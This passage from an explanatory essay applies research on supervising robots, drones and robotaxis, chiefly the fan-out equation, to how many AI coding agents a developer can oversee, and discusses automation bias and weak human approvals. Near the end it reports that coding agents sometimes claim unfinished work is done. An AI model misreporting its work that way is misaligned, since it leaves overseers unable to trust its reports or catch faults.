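Counting reverts captures some of this, but only when somebody notices the fault and chooses to undo the change. With agents it is often quicker to add a fix on top, and a change repaired that way isn't counted as a revert. A team that wants to know how much it is repairing also has to count later edits to recently merged code.

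Repeated prompts show how much effort a task takes from the developer. If the developer has to explain the returns policy to an agent four times before the form works, the team's statistics still show one merged change. A rise in corrections per finished task would suggest, well before customers notice problems, that someone is running more agents than they can brief properly. The number would need careful interpretation, since a person who has stopped checking the agents' work also stops correcting it.

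Customer results are the most direct measure of whether the software does its job. The shop could track how many customers finish a return without help, how often it refunds the wrong amount, and how many people write to complain. These numbers respond slowly and also change with prices, seasons and advertising. If the shop releases 20 changes in a week and complaints go up, it may not be able to tell which change was responsible.

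## How the accounts compare with research on supervising robots, drones and vehicles

Hardly any of the evidence on coding agents comes from experiments that give people different numbers of agents and compare what they get done. Researchers who study robots and drones have run such experiments for more than twenty years, largely because armed forces want one operator to control several vehicles. They have produced a simple equation for estimating how many machines a person can supervise, and a good deal of evidence about when it overestimates that number.

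### The fan-out equation

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich explain the equation with an imaginary robot crossing a field of rocks and trees. The user gives the robot a compass direction and a distance. The robot travels until it covers the distance or meets an obstacle, then stops and waits for a new direction.

Neglect time is how long the robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how much attention it needs before it can carry on. Suppose the robot travels alone for 50 seconds and the user needs 10 seconds to redirect it. The robot takes up 10 seconds of every 60, a sixth of the user's time, so the user could look after six robots. Six is the fan-out, the number of machines one person can keep usefully busy:

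fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

A longer neglect time raises the fan-out but doesn't always get more done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to reach its next obstacle, so the user can ignore it for longer but gains nothing. They also imagine a robot that takes its orders in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the orders could leave the user with less free time than before. Similarly, a developer who spends an hour on a specification so that an agent can work alone for half an hour has a fan-out of only 1.5.

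Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction into four steps. The user chooses which robot to help, works out its situation, decides what it should do, and turns that decision into commands. A display can nearly remove the first step by directing the user to the robot that most needs help, provided it picks the right one. A security system that looks for movement, for example, may keep showing the guard trees waving in the wind. Working out a robot's situation gets harder as the number of robots grows, and Olsen and Goodrich think this step is probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots become.

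They also suggest two ways to measure fan-out. A researcher can add robots until the total result stops improving, or give someone more robots than they can use and count how many are working on average. The situation of Superset's developers is much like the second case, because most of their agents spend longer waiting for review than working. Counting only the working agents gives a developer with six agents a fan-out below three, much closer to the three sessions that Microsoft's interviewees usually had open.

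### Waiting for an operator who hasn't noticed

The equation assumes that the user responds the moment a robot needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added two kinds of delay. A vehicle may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another one, or it may wait because the operator has lost awareness of the situation and doesn't realise that it needs anything. Their corrected equation is:

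fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot waits 15 seconds for a response, the fan-out falls from six to three. The correction counts waiting time as time the operator spends on the vehicle, because the vehicle performs below standard until somebody helps it. Cummings and Mitchell meant the result as an upper limit on how many vehicles one person could control, not a prediction of the actual number.

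They tested the idea on 12 people, nine of whom were military officers or in officer training. Each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. The drones flew themselves, and the operator changed their plans when something unexpected happened. Everyone did one 30-minute session with seven such events and another with 13.

Drones waited an average of 264 seconds because the operator had lost awareness, compared with 35 seconds in queues. The researchers inferred lost awareness when a drone needed help and the operator was idle. In the busier sessions, including the waits reduced the predicted number of drones by 36% to 67%, depending on the software.

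The reduction was 36% with software that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes to avoid them. Its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. The fan-out equation gives the number of machines that would fill all of a person's time, so someone with a calculated fan-out of six could run only four to stay below 70%.

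### From one drone to twelve missiles

In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (2007), Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared the largest number of vehicles that people had controlled in each of nine simulation studies and experimental conditions. Software handled the basic flying in all of them, but the operators' other work varied a lot.

| What the operator did | Most vehicles controlled |
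|---|---|
| Handled the route and the mission with little help | 1 |
| Handled both, with an autopilot or sound alerts | 2 |
| Mostly approved or rejected actions that the software proposed | 4–5 |
| Set overall goals for weapons that searched an area together | 8 |
| Kept aircraft safely apart, as an air traffic controller | 11 |
| Redirected missiles in flight | 12 |

People could supervise more vehicles when they had fewer decisions to make about each. But the studies also used different tasks, and most relied on expert observers to judge whether an operator's performance was acceptable. The largest number of vehicles someone can control may be higher than the best number. A model that put a price on missed targets, fuel and delays estimated the best number of combat drones at two to four, with much worse results beyond about five.

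The figure of twelve missiles comes from a study by Cummings and Guerlain, in which 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles and sent some of them to new targets. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. The missiles needed little detailed control because they were fast, flew one way and had limited fuel.

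In tests of the same missile system, participants also received chat messages, and the researchers told them repeatedly that answering these was their least important task. Cummings (2004), in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, reports that many unexpectedly still answered every message before dealing with a missile that urgently needed a new target. Those who did tended to perform worse overall, although the correlation was modest (0.29) and Cummings treats the analysis as exploratory.

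Operators can also handle more vehicles by giving up some control, but they may stop checking the software's proposed actions when these are usually right. This is called automation bias. In one of the drone experiments that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues reviewed, operators had got used to accepting the drones' proposals, and the drones attacked more objects that weren't targets. During the Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system, which gave its operators about 15 seconds to veto an attack, shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators lacked training, so automation bias was probably only part of the cause.

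### Four, eight and twelve search robots

Experiments with search robots provide some of the clearest evidence that adding machines can reduce total output. In *Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues, 2008), people used robots to search for disaster victims in a realistic simulation. Performance improved from four robots to eight, but fell from eight to twelve. Each increase added to the operators' workload, and each robot contributed less as the team grew.

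*How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009) reports the same pattern and suggests that one person can directly control at most 8 to 12 robots. The two papers share authors and describe their results in nearly the same words, so they may draw on the same data and shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

Operators in these searches had to send robots into new areas and spot victims in the robots' video. *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* separated the two jobs by having some people do only one of them. With twelve robots, people doing both jobs found half as many victims as people who only had to spot them, but explored about as much as people who only explored. This suggests that steering the robots was the limiting task.

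That result is a reason to automate the steering. Lewis, Lee and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Process and performance in human-robot teams*, using pairs of operators who had 24 robots between them. Performance improved when software planned the robots' paths, but the operators may have become less aware of what was happening.

Changing the display helped less. In *Scaling effects for synchronous vs. asynchronous video in multi-robot search* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009), operators used either live video or a display they didn't have to watch live. An earlier study had suggested that the second display made switching between robots less rushed, so the researchers expected it to help when operators had more robots. But overall performance was very similar with either display, whether operators had 4, 8 or 12 robots, and they marked victims' locations slightly more accurately with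 live video.

### Seventy people for 3,000 robotaxis

Robotaxi companies let machines work alone to a much greater extent. On 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any one time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per worker, though not every car is on the road at once.

The number of rides is a better measure of how little attention each car gets. With seventy people on duty at all times, the workers put in 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week. That leaves at most 1.8 minutes of a worker's time per ride, and less if workers spend part of a shift waiting for requests.

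A Waymo car sends a request when it needs information, a worker responds, and the car determines whether to use the advice. Waymo says its workers don't continuously monitor any vehicles, so none of them has to keep track of 43 cars. An operator therefore can't overlook a car in trouble the way Cummings and Mitchell's participants overlooked drones, but a car that doesn't detect its own mistake won't request help.

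Nobody outside the robotaxi companies can calculate a fan-out for their cars, because the companies won't disclose how often the cars need assistance. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies in 2026, and all seven refused to answer, according to its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Remote workers can help with a situation they haven't been following, but they can also misjudge it. The report describes a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. Waymo had said its cars could reject bad suggestions.

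### The equation with a coding agent's numbers

To apply the fan-out equation to a developer at the online shop, suppose each agent run takes 20 minutes. The developer spends 4 minutes writing each task and answering the agent's questions, 8 minutes reviewing the result, and 2 minutes remembering what the task was about. These numbers are invented, but a 20-minute run is within the range that OpenAI gave for Codex tasks in 2025.

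| Situation | Agent works alone | Attention per run | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and questions only | 20 minutes | 4 minutes | 6 |
| With 8 minutes of review | 20 minutes | 12 minutes | 2.7 |
| With 2 more minutes to remember the task | 20 minutes | 14 minutes | 2.4 |
| Longer run, same attention | 120 minutes | 14 minutes | 9.6 |
| Longer run, six times as much to review | 120 minutes | 54 minutes | 3.2 |

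Review time has the largest effect on how many agents a developer can run. A developer who counts only the time spent giving instructions will expect to run six agents but have time for only two or three. Longer runs help a lot if a two-hour result takes no longer to check than a 20-minute one, perhaps because a good set of tests covers both. If the longer run produces six times as much code and the developer reads all of it, the fan-out rises only from 2.4 to 3.2.

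Even so, longer runs help more than that small rise suggests. The developer can finish 4.3 short runs an hour if each takes 14 minutes of attention. Long runs take 54 minutes each, so the developer finishes only 1.1 an hour, but these contain as much work as 6.7 short ones. The developer gets about 55% more done because they write the instructions and recall the task once instead of six times.

For the earlier example of 30-minute tasks and 10-minute checks, the equation gives four agents instead of three, because it assumes that each agent waits for its check before starting another task. In both cases the developer checks six changes an hour.

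Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, also did the calculation in reverse, using the number of robots people kept busy to work out how much effort each robot took. If three agents that each work alone for 20 minutes fully occupy a developer, each run must take 10 minutes of the developer's attention. With fifty agents on 20-minute runs, each run could take only about 24 seconds of attention. The engineers at Kiro who run up to 50 agents must therefore have agents that work alone for much longer, or that deal mostly with other agents. Kathy Kam's description fits the second explanation, since the fifty include agents that plan and review.

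### Limits and remedies that look alike

Operators who approved each proposed action could control four or five drones, and developers who answer their agents' questions report similar numbers. The match is partly a coincidence, because the number depends on how long each machine works alone and how quickly a person can decide. But the reason for the limit is the same in both cases, which supports the choice of some developers to keep to a few sessions.

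The experiments with search robots also support the main claim of people who doubt the value of extra agents, that adding one more machine can reduce overall performance. However, performance improved from four robots to eight and fell only somewhere between eight and twelve, so the experiments don't suggest that two or three agents are already too many.

Very short runs are an exception. One developer who was faster with a single agent waited only 50 to 80 seconds for each response. If reading and answering a response took two minutes, the fan-out was about 1.5, so a second agent would have spent much of its time waiting for the developer.

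Queues and lost awareness occur in supervising both coding agents and machines. Microsoft's interviewees missed signals from their agents while looking at something else, much like the Navy personnel with their chat messages. Long and colleagues based their account of parallel coding partly on research into supervising machines. They also cite a six-week trial of three research agents working at once, in which users couldn't manage all the information. These findings favour running a small number of sessions, but the drone results also suggest a fairly simple improvement. If most of the delay comes from not noticing that a machine has stopped, a clear alert could save more time than faster decisions would.

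Better displays also had similar effects. In one of the drone studies, sound alerts raised the number of drones one person could control from one to two, and ParallelPilot added about one agent at the busiest moment. Neither gain is nearly enough to run dozens. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, one experienced operator could monitor the condition of up to 15 drones, but the researchers needed a separate study of how many the same kind of operator could direct on a mission. A larger number on a developer's dashboard can be misleading for the same reason, since the developer may be able to see that 15 agents are running without having time to judge what any of them has built.

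Operators controlled more vehicles as software took over more decisions, and Waymo's workers have less than two minutes per ride. This effect of automation is the best support for running dozens of agents. It should carry over to coding when agents can do most of the work and tests can check the result, as with the plugin upgrades that Willison ran side by side. But people in both fields approve things without looking closely, so if the safety of a large group of agents depends on occasional human approval, many of those approvals will probably offer little protection.

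### Where the comparison breaks down

A coding agent can usually wait safely for instructions, whereas a drone may fly into danger. If an agent stops with a question and gets its answer two hours later, the developer loses only time. Cummings and Mitchell's correction is therefore too severe for most coding. Suppose the developer with 14 minutes of attention per run also takes 10 minutes to notice that each agent has stopped. The corrected equation gives 1.8 agents instead of 2.4, but the developer could keep three open with no harm beyond some delay. This weakens the case against extra agents, as long as the developer doesn't rush the reviews to clear the queue. Waiting does cause some problems, since older branches conflict more often.

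Agents' changes also have to fit together in one codebase, whereas the fan-out equation assumes that each machine works independently. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* distinguishes independent robots, which add to a person's work in proportion to their number, from robots whose actions the person must coordinate. When robots need coordinating, the person's work grows faster than their number. A developer who has to settle every conflict between agents faces the same problem and should run fewer agents than the equation allows. Cursor's planner and worker agents reduced this burden somewhat by dividing the work and resolving conflicts themselves, which supports using large groups, at least on projects where the parts can be kept separate.

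Programming tasks also vary more than the tasks in the studies, most of which used identical vehicles doing the same job. Olsen and Goodrich expected a mix of robot types to be harder to supervise, because the user has to remember what each robot can do as well as what it is doing. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues thought variety might limit operators more than the number of vehicles does. Developers' accounts fit this idea. Willison, for example, could run the same upgrade in six windows, but four different problems could exhaust him. Large numbers of agents therefore look more plausible for repetitive work, and the doubts about extra agents are more convincing when every task is different.

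The experiments are also a poor test of exhaustion. Cummings and Mitchell's sessions lasted 30 minutes, and participants didn't have to work with the same drones the next day or explain their route choices to a colleague months later. Some people say they gave up parallel agents because they were tired or no longer understood their own software. Those effects would take weeks to appear, so the robot research neither confirms nor contradicts their accounts.

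The most important difference is that somebody has to judge code after the agent has finished. An operator can usually see soon afterwards whether a missile reached its new target or a robot found a victim, whereas the shop's developer may not learn for months that an agent has been refunding the wrong customers. Olsen and Goodrich recognised a milder version of this problem in a robot that speeds towards its target but into a dead end. It scores well on any measure of current progress, even though it will have to turn back.

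The fan-out model also assumes that the person finds out when a machine needs help. Coding agents sometimes report unfinished work as done, as happened with the unconnected database tool in Lyu and colleagues' experiment. The developer would then think the agent had finished when it still needed attention.

This favours running few enough agents to check each result properly when only a person can judge whether the work is right. The developer can run many more if reliable tests can check the work, as they could for most of SQLite's behaviour in Tim Sehn's project, though even Sehn's tests failed to detect the faulty storage.
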